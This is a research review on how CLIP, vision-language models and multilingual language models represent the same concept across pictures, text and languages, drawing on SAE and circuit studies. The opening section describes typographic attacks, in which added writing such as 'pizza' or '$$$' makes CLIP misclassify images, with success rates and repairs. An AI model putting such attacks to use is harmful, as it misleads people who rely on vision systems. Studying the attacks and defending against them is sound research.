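CLIP often fails to distinguish a picture of a written word from a picture of the thing the word names. This leaves it open to typographic attacks, in which writing added to a picture changes how CLIP classifies it. When Goh and colleagues placed the word "pizza" eight times over a photograph of a chihuahua, the probability of "Chihuahua" fell from 17.5% to 1.5%, and "pizza" ranked first at 83.7%. Handwritten labels on real objects often worked too.

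The researchers then measured several attacks on 1,000 photographs each. The writing changed only about 7% or 8% of the pixels.

| Added writing | Intended wrong answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

The attacks exploit associations in general, not just the association between a word and the thing it names. "Shark" names the animal in the wrong answer, but "meow" doesn't name a cat and "$$$" doesn't name a piggy bank.

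Merging the responses to an object and its written name loses information about which one was present. In a simplified example, suppose a neuron's activation is *s* + *w*, where *s* measures how much the picture looks like a spider and *w* measures how clearly it contains the word "spider". A photograph of a spider gives 3 + 0 = 3, and a photograph of a dog with "spider" written across it gives 0 + 3 = 3. Later computation that uses only the total must treat the two pictures the same way. Merging may well help with the task CLIP was trained on, because a picture with "pizza" on a sign probably has a caption about pizza, but it does harm when someone wants to know what object is in front of the camera.

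Goh and colleagues compare this to the Stroop effect, in which people are slower and make more mistakes naming the colour of ink when the word names a different colour, such as "green" in red ink. CLIP can't slow down to compensate as people can, and it made many errors when asked for the colour.

CLIP's image encoder still processes a written word and the object it names partly separately. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022) found a deep-rooted correlation between written words and the things they name. But *Dyslexify* (2025) traced much of the effect of writing to particular attention heads, components that move information between parts of the input. These heads are in the later half of the network and send information about the text to the position where the model builds its summary of the image. Disabling them improved performance on pictures with misleading text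 by up to 22% and reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than 1%. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) reports gains of up to 46.9% across five versions of CLIP from reducing how much such heads attend to the image. If the routes for words and objects had merged completely from the start, it would be impossible to block one and leave the other nearly intact.

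Newer systems still have the problem, partly because many use CLIP as their image encoder. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) applied a similar repair inside several large vision-language models and improved their answers to questions about pictures with misleading text. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites the SCAM benchmark, on which misleading text reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%.

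### From CLIP to language models

Unlike the Spider-Man neuron, the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to both pictures and typed text, which CLIP sends to separate encoders. It also responds to text in different scripts, whereas Goh and colleagues found no case of CLIP connecting words in a non-Latin script with their meanings.

Claude may have more than one feature for the bridge. The SAE was trained without pictures, so it would probably have missed a second bridge feature that only pictures activate. Even for text, its dictionary was incomplete. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Claude may identify some places by combining features, much as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City.

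*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* proposes finding every occurrence of the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" in a large body of text and plotting the feature's response. If the feature were often inactive, something else in the model would presumably be processing the name in those passages.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Julius Tarng, Purvi Goel and Isaac Kauvar looked for shared features in drawings made of text. ASCII art arranges keyboard characters into a picture, and SVG is a code format that describes shapes such as circles and curves. The researchers removed all comments and descriptions from smiley faces in both formats and gave the faces to Claude Haiku 3.5. One feature responded to the eyes in both formats and to prose about eyes in several languages.

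The feature's response depended on context. It activated on an "@" below the top of an ASCII head, but not on an "@" alone. In SVG, it responded to a small circle as an eye only after a larger circle had established the face. When the researchers moved the eyes ahead of everything else in the drawing, the response disappeared. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar features for other parts of the body, which sometimes responded to the wrong part of the drawing. After the researchers moved a dog's mouth away from its eyes in the code, the "mouth" feature responded most strongly to the dog's red collar.

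Anthropic asks readers to treat these results as preliminary. Unlike the CLIP findings, they come only from text inputs, so they don't cover photographs, and they concern features for kinds, such as eyes and mouths, rather than individuals.

The note also contains a possible pair of co-referring features. It distinguishes features that respond to something in the input from features that help to produce it in the output. One output feature, "say smile", is active where the next word is likely to be "smile". Steering against it made Claude draw a frown instead of a smile, in both SVG and ASCII. Since the feature affects the shape of a drawn mouth, it seems to concern smiles and not just the word. If the model also has a feature for recognising smiles, the two would share a referent but have different effects. That would still not be a Frege case if the model can pass information from one to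 the other, as it presumably does when it copies a smiling face.

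## Why do image features and text features for the same concept come apart?

CLIP processes pictures and captions in separate encoders but puts their embeddings in the same space. SAEs trained on both kinds of embedding often have one latent that responds to pictures of a thing and another that responds to captions about it, which researchers call the modality split. Because the space is shared, the embeddings of a picture of a jet and the caption "a jet" could contain the same direction, in which case one would expect the SAE to have a single latent for jets. The split could come from the SAE or from the model, and there is evidence for both.

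### Latents that respond to one modality

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on CLIP and three other models that handle both images and text: SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. The training data were 600,000 embeddings from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. To measure how far each latent favours one modality, they defined a modality score:

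modality score of latent *i* = *Iᵢ* / (*Iᵢ* + *Tᵢ*)

Here *Iᵢ* is the latent's average activation on images and *Tᵢ* is its average on text. A latent that averages 0.09 on images and 0.01 on text scores 0.9. A score of 1 means only images activate the latent, 0 means only text does, and 0.5 means its average activation is the same on both.

In all four models, the scores cluster at the two extremes. Some latents score around 0.5, but they rarely activate on the models' embeddings. Papadimitriou and colleagues call a latent's average activation its energy, and almost all of the energy is in latents that respond to only one modality.

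These results would mean little if every SAE found different latents, so the researchers trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP2 embeddings from different random starting points. They paired up the latents of any two SAEs to make the paired directions as similar as possible, then averaged the cosine similarities. The average was only 0.16 across all 4,096 latents, but 0.92 across the 512 with the most energy, which account for about 99% of the total energy. The most-used latents also stayed much the same when the training data varied from five images per text to five texts per image.

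The separation therefore doesn't depend on one training run, although all the SAEs could still share the same error. The figures are weaker evidence for individual people and places than for common categories, because the stable latents respond to things like "red" or "two women", while latents for rare subjects such as yaks tend to be unstable. A latent for one particular bridge would probably be unstable too.

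### How an SAE can create a split

Papadimitriou and colleagues also tested whether the latents' directions encode modality, by using each direction as a simple classifier to separate image embeddings from text embeddings. Many directions did hardly better than chance, including those of latents that respond to only one modality.

Their explanation is that an SAE discards low scores. Suppose it keeps only scores above 0.35. On one latent, captions about bananas score 0.40, pictures of bananas score 0.30, and everything else scores about zero. Most pictures and captions therefore score about zero, so the score barely helps to tell the two kinds of input apart. But the latent activates only on captions, because the banana pictures fall just below the cut-off. The model may have a single banana direction that is slightly weaker in pictures, but a researcher who looked only at the latent's activations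 would take it for a text feature.

This probably explains only part of the split. Directions that are nearly neutral between modalities mostly belong to latents with little energy. Many of the most-used latents have directions that separate images from text almost perfectly, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. Neutral directions can also differ from each other. For example, a model might have one direction for pictures of bananas and another for captions about them, even if neither helps separate images from text in general.

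If the latents are mostly separate, something must still connect them, since these models are good at matching pictures with captions. Papadimitriou and colleagues look for the connections with a bridge score, which they compute for every pair of latents:

bridge score of *i* and *j* = average(*zᵢ* × *zⱼ*) × cos(*dᵢ*, *dⱼ*)

The average is over matching image–caption pairs, where *zᵢ* is latent *i*'s activation on the image and *zⱼ* is latent *j*'s activation on the caption. Two latents score highly only if they tend to activate on matching inputs and have similar directions, as measured by the cosine. In CLIP, this score connects a text latent for "banana" to image latents for bananas on a table, in someone's hand or cut up.

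Two latents can have a high bridge score without sharing a referent. An image latent for surfboards connects to a cluster of related descriptions, some of which may be about things that merely appear alongside surfboards. Including cosine similarity makes the score more selective than correlation alone, but latents for related things can also have similar directions.

### Different directions for the same concept

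Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Same Concept, Different Directions* that the split comes at least partly from the model itself. They trained separate SAEs on image and text embeddings so that neither modality could influence the other's latents. They then found pairs of image and text latents that activated together on matching inputs, and measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between their directions. If both modalities used the same directions, the distances would be close to zero.

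In tests of four models, including CLIP and SigLIP2, latents that activated together more reliably had more similar directions. But even when the correlation was at least 0.8, the distances between their directions stayed clearly above zero. In one CLIP pair, both latents respond to baseball and their activations have a correlation of 0.67, but their directions are 0.42 apart.

Correlated latents may stand for different things, so Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison using COCO's human labels, which list the objects in each photograph. For each of 65 categories, they found the image latent that best distinguished photographs containing the object from the rest, and the text latent that best distinguished captions mentioning it from the rest. The mean cosine distance between the two latents was 0.511, equivalent to an angle of about 61 degrees.

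The same labels can be used to measure directly how often image and text features differ. In an SAE trained on both modalities together, the best latent for a category's images was also the best latent for its captions in only 16 of the 65 categories. The labels leave some doubt about what a latent refers to, because a latent could pick out photographs of surfboards by responding to waves.

Some of the distance must also be error, since an SAE only estimates the model's directions. Lee and colleagues estimated this error by comparing SAEs trained on the same modality from different random starting points. The table gives average distances for latents whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.6.

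| Comparison | Mean cosine distance |
|---|---|
| Image latents with image latents | 0.168 |
| Text latents with text latents | 0.170 |
| Image latents with text latents | 0.560 |
| Image with text, both in the most stable 10% | 0.34 |
| Image with text, both in the most stable 5% | 0.27 |

Error alone seems to produce a distance of about 0.17, well short of 0.56. The drop to 0.27 for the most stable latents is harder to interpret. Unstable latents may have inflated the overall average, in which case the model's own directions are closer together than 0.511 suggests. Stable latents may also tend to represent common concepts, and common concepts may be better aligned. Lee and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Training raises the similarity between matching images and captions, and common concepts contribute more to that similarity, so aligning their directions raises it more.

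### One latent or two

If the directions do differ, an SAE can reconstruct embeddings better by representing them separately. Lee and colleagues prove this for a simplified SAE that uses one latent at a time, assuming that an embedding is a sum of concept directions and that very few concepts are present at once. With *n* concepts, each with an image direction and a text direction, an SAE with at least 2*n* latents reconstructs the embeddings best by giving each of the 2*n* directions its own latent.

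An example shows what sharing would cost. Let *u* be the image direction for a concept and *v* the text direction, both of length 1, with a cosine of ρ = 0.489. This is the cosine that corresponds to the mean distance of 0.511. The best single direction for both, *w*, lies halfway between them. The cosine of *u* with *w* is

√((1 + ρ) / 2) = √0.7445 ≈ 0.863

The closest an SAE can get to *u* using only *w* is therefore 0.863*w*, which has a squared length of about 0.745. One shared latent thus loses (1 − 0.489) / 2 ≈ 0.256, or about 26%, of the squared length of *u*, and by symmetry the same share of *v*. With a separate latent along each direction, the SAE can reconstruct both vectors exactly.

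An SAE with fewer than 2*n* latents has to merge some directions, and the proof shows that it merges whichever directions lose the least when combined. If all concepts are equally strong, those tend to be the ones at the smallest angle to each other, whatever they represent. Suppose the image directions for sky and sea have a cosine of 0.8, while the image and text directions for sky have a cosine of 0.489. Merging the image directions for sky and sea loses 10% of each direction, while merging the two directions for sky loses 26%. An SAE that was one latent short would therefore use one latent for pictures of sky and pictures of sea, but separate latents for pictures of sky and captions about it.

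A smaller SAE does not reliably remove the split, and its merging two latents is weak evidence that the model has only one feature. Some newer SAE designs push image and text latents together during training, but this worsens reconstruction when the directions differ.

For CLIP, the evidence favours two features over one. Whether they make a Frege case depends on how CLIP compares pictures with captions. A concept present with strength 1 in both an image and a caption adds the cosine between its image and text directions to the dot product of the two embeddings. A picture of a banana and a caption about a banana would gain 0.489 this way, compared with 1 if the directions were identical and 0 if they were perpendicular. The shared concept therefore still raises the match score, though by less than it could. This differs considerably from the case of a thinker who has no idea that two representations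 stand for the same thing.

### The modality gap

The modality split concerns individual concepts. It is easy to confuse with the modality gap, in which whole image embeddings and text embeddings occupy different regions of the shared space. In CLIP and SigLIP, an image embedding is on average more similar to another image embedding than to a text embedding.

Lee and colleagues prove that if there is a gap, at least one concept must have different directions for images and text. They assume that an image and its caption contain exactly the same concepts at the same strengths, but captions leave things out. Suppose a photograph shows a jet, a runway and some sky, and its caption mentions only the jet. If the three concepts have perpendicular directions and equal strength, the cosine between the embeddings is 1/√3, or about 0.58, even if images and text use the same direction for "jet". So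 the gap alone is much weaker evidence of separate features than the measured directions are.

Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) credits its discovery to Liang and colleagues in 2022, who suggested that it exists before training starts. An encoder with random weights tends to put all its embeddings in a narrow cone, so two encoders start with different cones, and training then keeps them separate.

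Training could preserve the gap between image and text features because CLIP's loss depends on the differences between scores. Scores of 0.9 for a real pair and 0.7 for a wrong one give the same loss as 0.3 and 0.1, since the difference is the same. Moving all the images closer to all the captions would raise every score without making real pairs easier to tell from wrong ones.

Other proposed causes are mismatched images and captions in the training data, the factor CLIP uses to scale its scores, too little training, and images containing more information than captions. The evidence conflicts. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) cites experiments in which neither the starting weights nor differences in the data accounted for CLIP's gap, and concludes that there is still no mechanistic explanation.

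The gap also has no consistent effect on behaviour. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) reviews work which found that closing the gap helps models retrieve the right image for a caption but has little effect on how accurately they classify images. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that both the gap's effects and the remedies vary from task to task. A gap between embeddings therefore can't show that a model uses its image features and text features differently. To find out whether it does, it helps to look at models that do more with a picture than compare it with a caption.

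### Visual tokens in a language model

A generative vision-language model writes answers to questions about pictures. Most of the models whose internals researchers have studied combine an image encoder, often CLIP's, with a language model. Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The encoder turns a picture into a sequence of visual tokens, each a list of numbers, and a small network called an adapter converts these into a form that the language model can process alongside the text. Pictures and words then pass through the same layers, so they could activate the same features.

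In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) looked for the layer where this begins. They connected CLIP's image encoder to the language model Gemma-2-2b through an adapter and trained only the adapter. Because the language model didn't change, they could use existing SAEs trained on its activations on text. In the early layers, these SAEs reconstructed the visual tokens poorly and needed many latents to do it. By about layer 18 of 26, they reconstructed the tokens much better with far fewer latents, and the descriptions of the strongest latents often matched something in the picture.

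Here the language model could not adapt to pictures, which may have delayed the match. But models trained in other ways give broadly similar results. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma-3-4B using transcoders, which are like SAEs but imitate one step of a model's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. Features that respond to both a thing's appearance and its meaning appeared only in the higher layers. Visually similar features also tended to activate together, so part of the language model seems to have a separate space for visual information.

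A model's representations of pictures and text may not match at all. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), visual tokens in a LLaMA model did not resemble text activations at any layer unless the researchers trained them to. But *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found in an exploratory test of LLaVA 1.5 that, for most of the categories examined, the latents most active for pictures of a category overlapped with those most active for text about it.

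These results suggest that image and text representations become similar only in late layers, but this may depend on the comparison. *LatentLens* (2026) compared visual tokens with a language model's representations of words in context, and found that between 60% and 85% of the tokens resembled words related to the picture in nearly every layer, including the earliest. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) used a stricter test and found that fewer than 7% of visual tokens carried the label of an object in the picture, even at the best layer.

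*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* also offers a way to reconcile early and late matches. It found that the adapter aligns visual tokens with the language model's middle layers. The image encoder has already processed the picture before it reaches the language model, while the text has had no comparable processing. A comparison at layer 2 is therefore between a nearly finished representation of a picture and an early representation of a word.

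*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that fits this account. The researchers copied activations from layers 2–4 of PaliGemma-3B into layers 15–17. Doing this to the visual tokens hardly changed the model's predictions, by an average of 0.20 on a standard measure. Doing it to the text tokens changed them drastically, by 34.23. The processing in between evidently mattered little for the visual tokens.

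A picture of a jet may activate a jet direction from the first layers, while the word "jet" may produce a similar direction only halfway through the model. This partial match may be of little use if the computation that uses the direction happens at a particular layer.

### Separate circuits for the same task

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared the circuits that vision-language models use for the same task presented as a picture and as text. They tested Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B on five tasks, such as counting objects, doing sums and recalling a fact about a person or landmark. For each task, they found the smallest set of components that reproduced more than 80% of the model's performance. On average, the picture and text versions shared only 18% of their components.

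Low overlap doesn't show that the circuits do different things, because different components can have the same function. To test this, the researchers swapped parts of the two circuits. They distinguished the components that process the picture or its text equivalent, those that process the question, and those that produce the answer.

| Components that process | Overlap between circuits | Effect of exchanging them |
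|---|---|---|
| The picture, or the text in its place | Almost none | Performance falls to the level of random components |
| The question | 12% | Little change |
| The answer | 38% | Little change |

The circuits for the question and the answer are thus mostly redundant, like H and P in the version of the toy network where both had the same effects on everything downstream. The important difference is in how the models process the picture.

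Nikankin and colleagues suspected that visual tokens come to resemble text too late for the rest of the model to make full use of them. They copied visual tokens from later layers, where the resemblance is greater, into earlier ones. Accuracy on the picture tasks rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the accuracy gap with text. The same procedure usually helped less on text, so the gain probably didn't come from extra computation alone. But on factual recall, the task most like a Frege case, the gains were only 0.3, 2.4 and 1.8 points.

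### Recognising a thing without recalling facts about it

A more direct test is to ask a model the same question about one entity, once with its picture and once with its name. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, ran this test on 14 vision-language models. A typical question shows a picture of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asks which country it is in. They first asked each model what the picture showed and discarded the question if the model answered incorrectly. They then compared the model's answers when given the picture with answers when given the name. If the model was built on an existing language model, they put the name versions of the questions to that original language model.

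Eleven of the 14 models did worse with pictures. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 questions for five models, with and without a prompt to reason step by step before answering.

| Model | Name | Picture | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |
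| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |

Misidentified pictures have to be discarded, because otherwise a model may do worse on pictures only because it doesn't recognize what they show. *GraphSeer* (2026) reports a similar shortfall in a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B. On two benchmarks, the model answered 6% and 11% of questions correctly when shown a photograph of the entity, and 8% and 14% when given its name. But it could name the entity in only 35% and 47% of the photographs, so failures of recognition might explain the whole difference.

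The LLaVA models seem to recognize the subject of a picture too late for their early layers to retrieve facts about it. When a text-only language model processes a name, its early layers retrieve facts about the thing named, and later layers use those facts to produce an answer. Venhoff and colleagues found that the LLaVA models used only the later stage when the entity was shown in a picture. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations had trouble identifying the subject of a picture until the middle layers, which come after the layers that retrieve facts.

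The researchers then took questions that LLaVA models got wrong from the picture but the original language models got right from the name. They recorded the language models' early-layer activations for the name and copied them into the LLaVA models as those models processed the picture. This corrected 35% of the answers, compared with 16% when they copied the same activations to random positions. So the LLaVA models could sometimes use the facts when given them.

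Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both stages for pictures as well as names and lost little or no accuracy. Both had much more training on images and text together than LLaVA models had, which suggests the failure comes from how LLaVA models are built and trained.

The LLaVA models come closer to a Frege case than CLIP does. The picture and the name have the same referent, but they reach the model by different routes and lead to different answers. These models can name what they see, so something in them connects the picture with the name. Step-by-step reasoning lets a model write down the name and then use it like any other name in the text. It raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy on pictures by nine points and brought GPT-4o's level with its accuracy on names. In those models the connection exists but isn't always available in time, much as a person might recognise an actor's face but remember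 the films only after saying the name. LLaVA-1.5-7B is more puzzling because reasoning did not help it, even though it had identified every entity correctly.

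## Does a model use one feature or several when an entity is named in different languages?

In "A Puzzle about Belief" (1979), Saul Kripke describes Pierre, who grows up in France speaking only French. Pierre hears about a beautiful city called Londres and concludes, "Londres est jolie." Later he moves to a run-down part of London and learns English from his neighbours, who know no French. He denies "London is pretty" in English but still accepts "Londres est jolie" in French, because he doesn't realize that the two names refer to the same city.

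Kripke's puzzle is about what Pierre believes. His French statement "Londres est jolie" suggests he believes that London is pretty, while what he says in English suggests he believes the opposite. Pierre has made no error of logic, but he doesn't know that the two names refer to one city, so he could not translate "Londres" into English. Translation is therefore a useful check on a language model. If a model gives conflicting answers about Londres and London but can translate one name as the other, it has a connection that Pierre lacks, even if it doesn't use that connection when it answers.

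### A shared middle

In the usual picture, a multilingual model has three stages. Early layers process the words of a particular language, which includes assembling names from tokens. Middle layers represent concepts in much the same form for every language, and late layers turn the result into words in the language of the answer. If this is right, "Londres" and "London" activate different features in the early layers but the same feature in the middle layers. The middle layers should then compute the same facts about the city from either name, as in the version of the toy network that used only the sum of H and P.

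The most detailed evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025), which traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. It uses attribution graphs, which map how the features active on a prompt influence each other and the output. In all three languages, the same features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the prompt and helped the model choose a word for "big" in that language.

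Of the 27 features in the parts of the graphs that the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. But only 10 appeared in all three graphs after the researchers pruned each graph to its most influential features. Some of that drop may reflect small differences in influence, since a feature can fall just above the cut-off in French and just below it in Chinese. The drop still shows that a feature can respond to a concept in three languages without mattering equally to the answer in each.

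The researchers then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot". In both experiments, the replacement features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. Replacing the features that track the prompt's language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The synonym swap needed six times the features' normal activation, so it is better evidence that later layers can use these features in any language than that they normally rely on them this heavily.

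To see how far this generalises, the researchers ran the model on paragraphs about many subjects and on translations of them, and measured the overlap in active features at each layer:

overlap = features active on both versions / features active on either version

If 400 features are active on an English paragraph, 400 on its French translation and 200 on both, the overlap is 200/600, or about 33%. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages that don't share an alphabet. According to Anthropic's shorter account of the work, the proportion of shared features in Haiku is more than twice the smaller model's.

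The overlap also depends on how much text came earlier in the prompt. In a preliminary follow-up, Anthropic found that the last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs shared more features than the first sentences did. Unrelated sentences showed the opposite trend, so the increase probably reflects meaning rather than features that become active in any long text. Most tests of factual knowledge use one-line questions, where a name may therefore share fewer features across languages than it would at the end of a paragraph.

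Neither experiment shows whether a model uses one feature or several for an individual named in different languages, because "small" and "hot" are properties and the paragraphs mix many kinds of content. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is better evidence about individuals, since it responds to mentions of the bridge in several languages.

### Is the shared middle just English?

Most language models learn mainly from English text, so the shared features might be English features that the model also uses for other languages. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, multilingual features often have stronger direct effects on English output words than on French or Chinese ones, which gives this idea some support.

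Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested it by controlling the training data. They trained small models on mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, in which English made up anything from 90% to 20% of the text. One more model learned from equal parts of the other four languages and no English. The researchers then trained transcoders on the models and scored each feature by how evenly its activity spread across languages:

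score = −(Σ *pₗ* ln *pₗ*) / ln *L*

*L* is the number of languages, and *pₗ* is the share of the feature's activity that occurs on passages in language *l*. With five languages, a feature active only on French scores 0, and one equally active on all five scores 1. A feature split evenly between French and German scores ln 2 / ln 5, or about 0.43.

In the 12-layer models, the average score started low, rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the output, regardless of the share of English in the training data. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, with scores peaking in layers 5 and 6. Four-layer models did not, so a model may need a certain depth to develop separate stages. A high score only means that a feature is active in many languages. A feature that responds to any list of numbers would score well even if it didn't stand for the same thing each time. But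 Harrasse and colleagues also traced circuits for individual sentences and again found multilingual groups of features in the middle layers.

In a model trained mostly on English, the feature that different languages share can still be close to the English word. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) examined which words the middle layers of three models would predict during translation. At one stage, Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B favoured English words even when neither language in the prompt was English. mGPT, whose training data had no dominant language, showed no such stage. This difference matters little for Frege cases, because the French and Russian names for London lead to a shared feature whether that feature is close to the English word or neutral between languages.

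### Moving a concept from one language to another

Showing that a model uses the same representation across languages is stronger evidence of sharing than showing that the representation is active in each of them. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) tests use with a form of activation patching that Clément Dumas and colleagues introduced. The researchers record the model's activations while it translates the single word for "mill" between several pairs of languages, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian, and average them. They then ask it to translate "skirt" from Estonian into French, and replace its activations on the Estonian word with the average. If the model writes "moulin", French for "mill", the activations must have carried the concept in a form that the model could use to produce French, although none of them came from a French prompt.

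Körner and colleagues did this with 256 pairs of nouns at 26 points in the training of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model built mainly for European languages. From early in training, the patched model produced the new word about as accurately as it normally translated that word, or more accurately, for most language pairs. They also compared patches averaged over many languages with patches made while the model copied an English word. If separate concepts for each language had formed first and merged later, the English patches should have worked much earlier in training than the averaged ones. They worked only slightly earlier when the output was English, and no earlier when it was Russian or Chinese. So EuroLLM doesn't seem to start with separate concepts for the same thing, as Pierre does, and gradually merge them.

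How well a language connected to the shared concepts depended roughly on its share of the training data. In the last tenth of training, EuroLLM was trained on texts aligned across many languages rather than mainly with English, and it got better at translating less common languages such as Estonian and Finnish.

The averaging limits what this experiment can show about Frege cases, because it cancels whatever is peculiar to one language. The French word "avocat", for example, means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and patching moved the model's English translation from "avocado" to "attorney", because the other languages use different words for the two. If a model's representation of "Londres" contained information that its representation of "London" lacked, averaging would tend to remove it. The method also worked less well for rare words, some of which the patched model almost never got right,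 and most names of people and places are rarer than "mill" or "skirt".

*Separating Syntax from Language* avoids the averaging by copying activations from a single run. In one example, Llama 3 8B is translating "I saw the green car" into French, and the next word should be "voiture" ("car") because French puts the noun before this adjective. The researchers copy in activations from a run that is translating "I saw the red chair" into Dutch, where the adjective comes first.

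| Layer copied from the Dutch run | Next word | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier than 14 | voiture (French, "car") | Nothing |
| 14 | verte (French, "green") | Word order |
| 17 | groene (Dutch, "green") | Word order and language |
| 19 | rode (Dutch, "red") | Word order, language and concept |

Between layers 14 and 19, the patch can change the word order or the language while the output still describes the green car. The same sequence appeared in eight of nine combinations of model and grammatical construction. In the ninth, word order and language changed together, but the concept still changed last. A model with separate representations of "green" for French and Dutch would have trouble producing "groene" here, since the only information about green comes from a run that would have produced French.

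### A feature for French is not a feature for Londres

SAE studies also find latents that respond to only one language. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched about two million latents across all layers of Llama 3.2 1B and found 540 that were specific to one of 15 languages, or less than 0.03%. Most of these were in the middle to late layers, while latents shared by at least nine of the languages were mostly in the early to middle layers.

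Each of these 540 latents is a feature for a particular language. A latent qualified if it was active on more than 10% of the tokens in a language and in at least 98% of the example texts, and if its rate in every other language was less than half as high. One of the English latents responds to the fillers and repetitions of conversation, and another to elements of factual writing such as numbers, dates and conjunctions. A latent that responded only to "Londres" would not qualify, because the word makes up far less than 10% of the tokens in ordinary French text.

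The filter may also explain why so few of these latents were in the early layers, where the three-stage picture predicts language-specific features. Harrasse and colleagues found that language-specific features there often respond to single words, and features that do would activate too rarely to pass the filter.

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) took many pairs of words that translate each other, subtracted one word's vector from the other's, and averaged the differences to get a direction for, say, English to French. In three models, the directions for unrelated contrasts were nearly perpendicular after a correction for correlations in the vocabulary, and related languages overlapped more. But averaging over hundreds of different words removes what any one of them stands for, so the result describes how models separate French from English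 without showing whether they represent London and Londres separately.

| Feature | Active on | Could it be part of a Frege case about London? |
|---|---|---|
| French | Almost any French text | No, because it doesn't stand for London |
| London in any language | "London", "Londres", "Londra" | Not if the model handles all the names through it |
| London in French | "Londres" only | Yes, if another feature handles "London" |

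Claude 3.5 Haiku does have features for a concept in one language, such as one that promotes a Chinese word for "big". These features are on the output side, and the shared features for largeness feed into all of them. Because they have a common source, they are not a Frege case. For a Frege case, the features would have to stay separate through the layers where the model retrieves what it has learned about the city.

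To look for features specific to one entity in one language, researchers would need a different filter from Andrylie and colleagues'. For example, they could collect passages about London in several languages and look for latents that are active on the French passages but not on the English ones or on French passages about other cities. They would still have to intervene on any latent that passed to show that the model uses it to answer questions about London.

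### Facts that a model recalls in only one language

Models often answer a question correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. If the middle layers were fully shared across languages, a fact learned in one language would be available in every other language.

Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, made an early attempt to measure this using Frege's ideas. They tested a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. They used "sense" loosely, for any translation or paraphrase that preserves meaning. The model produced the translations and paraphrases itself, so if its answers then differed, it was inconsistent across wordings it had itself given as equivalent. To measure random variation, they also asked the original English questions twice.

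GPT-3.5 gave the same answer 88.9% of the time when a question about Olympic downhill skiing medals was repeated, but only 61.5% of the time when it was paraphrased. Asked who won the women's bronze in 1988, it named Brigitte Oertli under one wording and Karin Dedler under the other. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, its English and German answers agreed in only 51.2% of cases.

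This is a weaker test of Frege cases than its terminology suggests. In the factual questions, the model translated only the template, such as "In what year was the writer [name] born?", so Friedrich Schiller was "Friedrich Schiller" in every language. The inconsistencies therefore show that the wording of a question can affect the model's answer, but not that the model had two representations of Schiller.

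Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, come much closer to Kripke's example, because they test both recall and translation. They asked 12 models about 2,619 facts in 17 languages, with the names translated too. For each pair of languages, they computed

consistency = facts correct in both languages / facts correct in at least one

If a model gets 60 facts right in both French and Japanese and another 20 in only one of the two, its consistency is 60/80, or 0.75. Facts it gets wrong in both languages don't count, so they don't lower the score. The researchers also asked each model to translate the two names in every fact, such as "France" and "Paris", in both directions. In a third test, they repeated the factual questions with the subject's English name added in brackets, as in "フランス (France)".

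| Model | Consistency | Consistency with English name added | Facts for which the model translated neither name in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.78 | 0.83 | Less than 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.67 | 0.73 | 2% |
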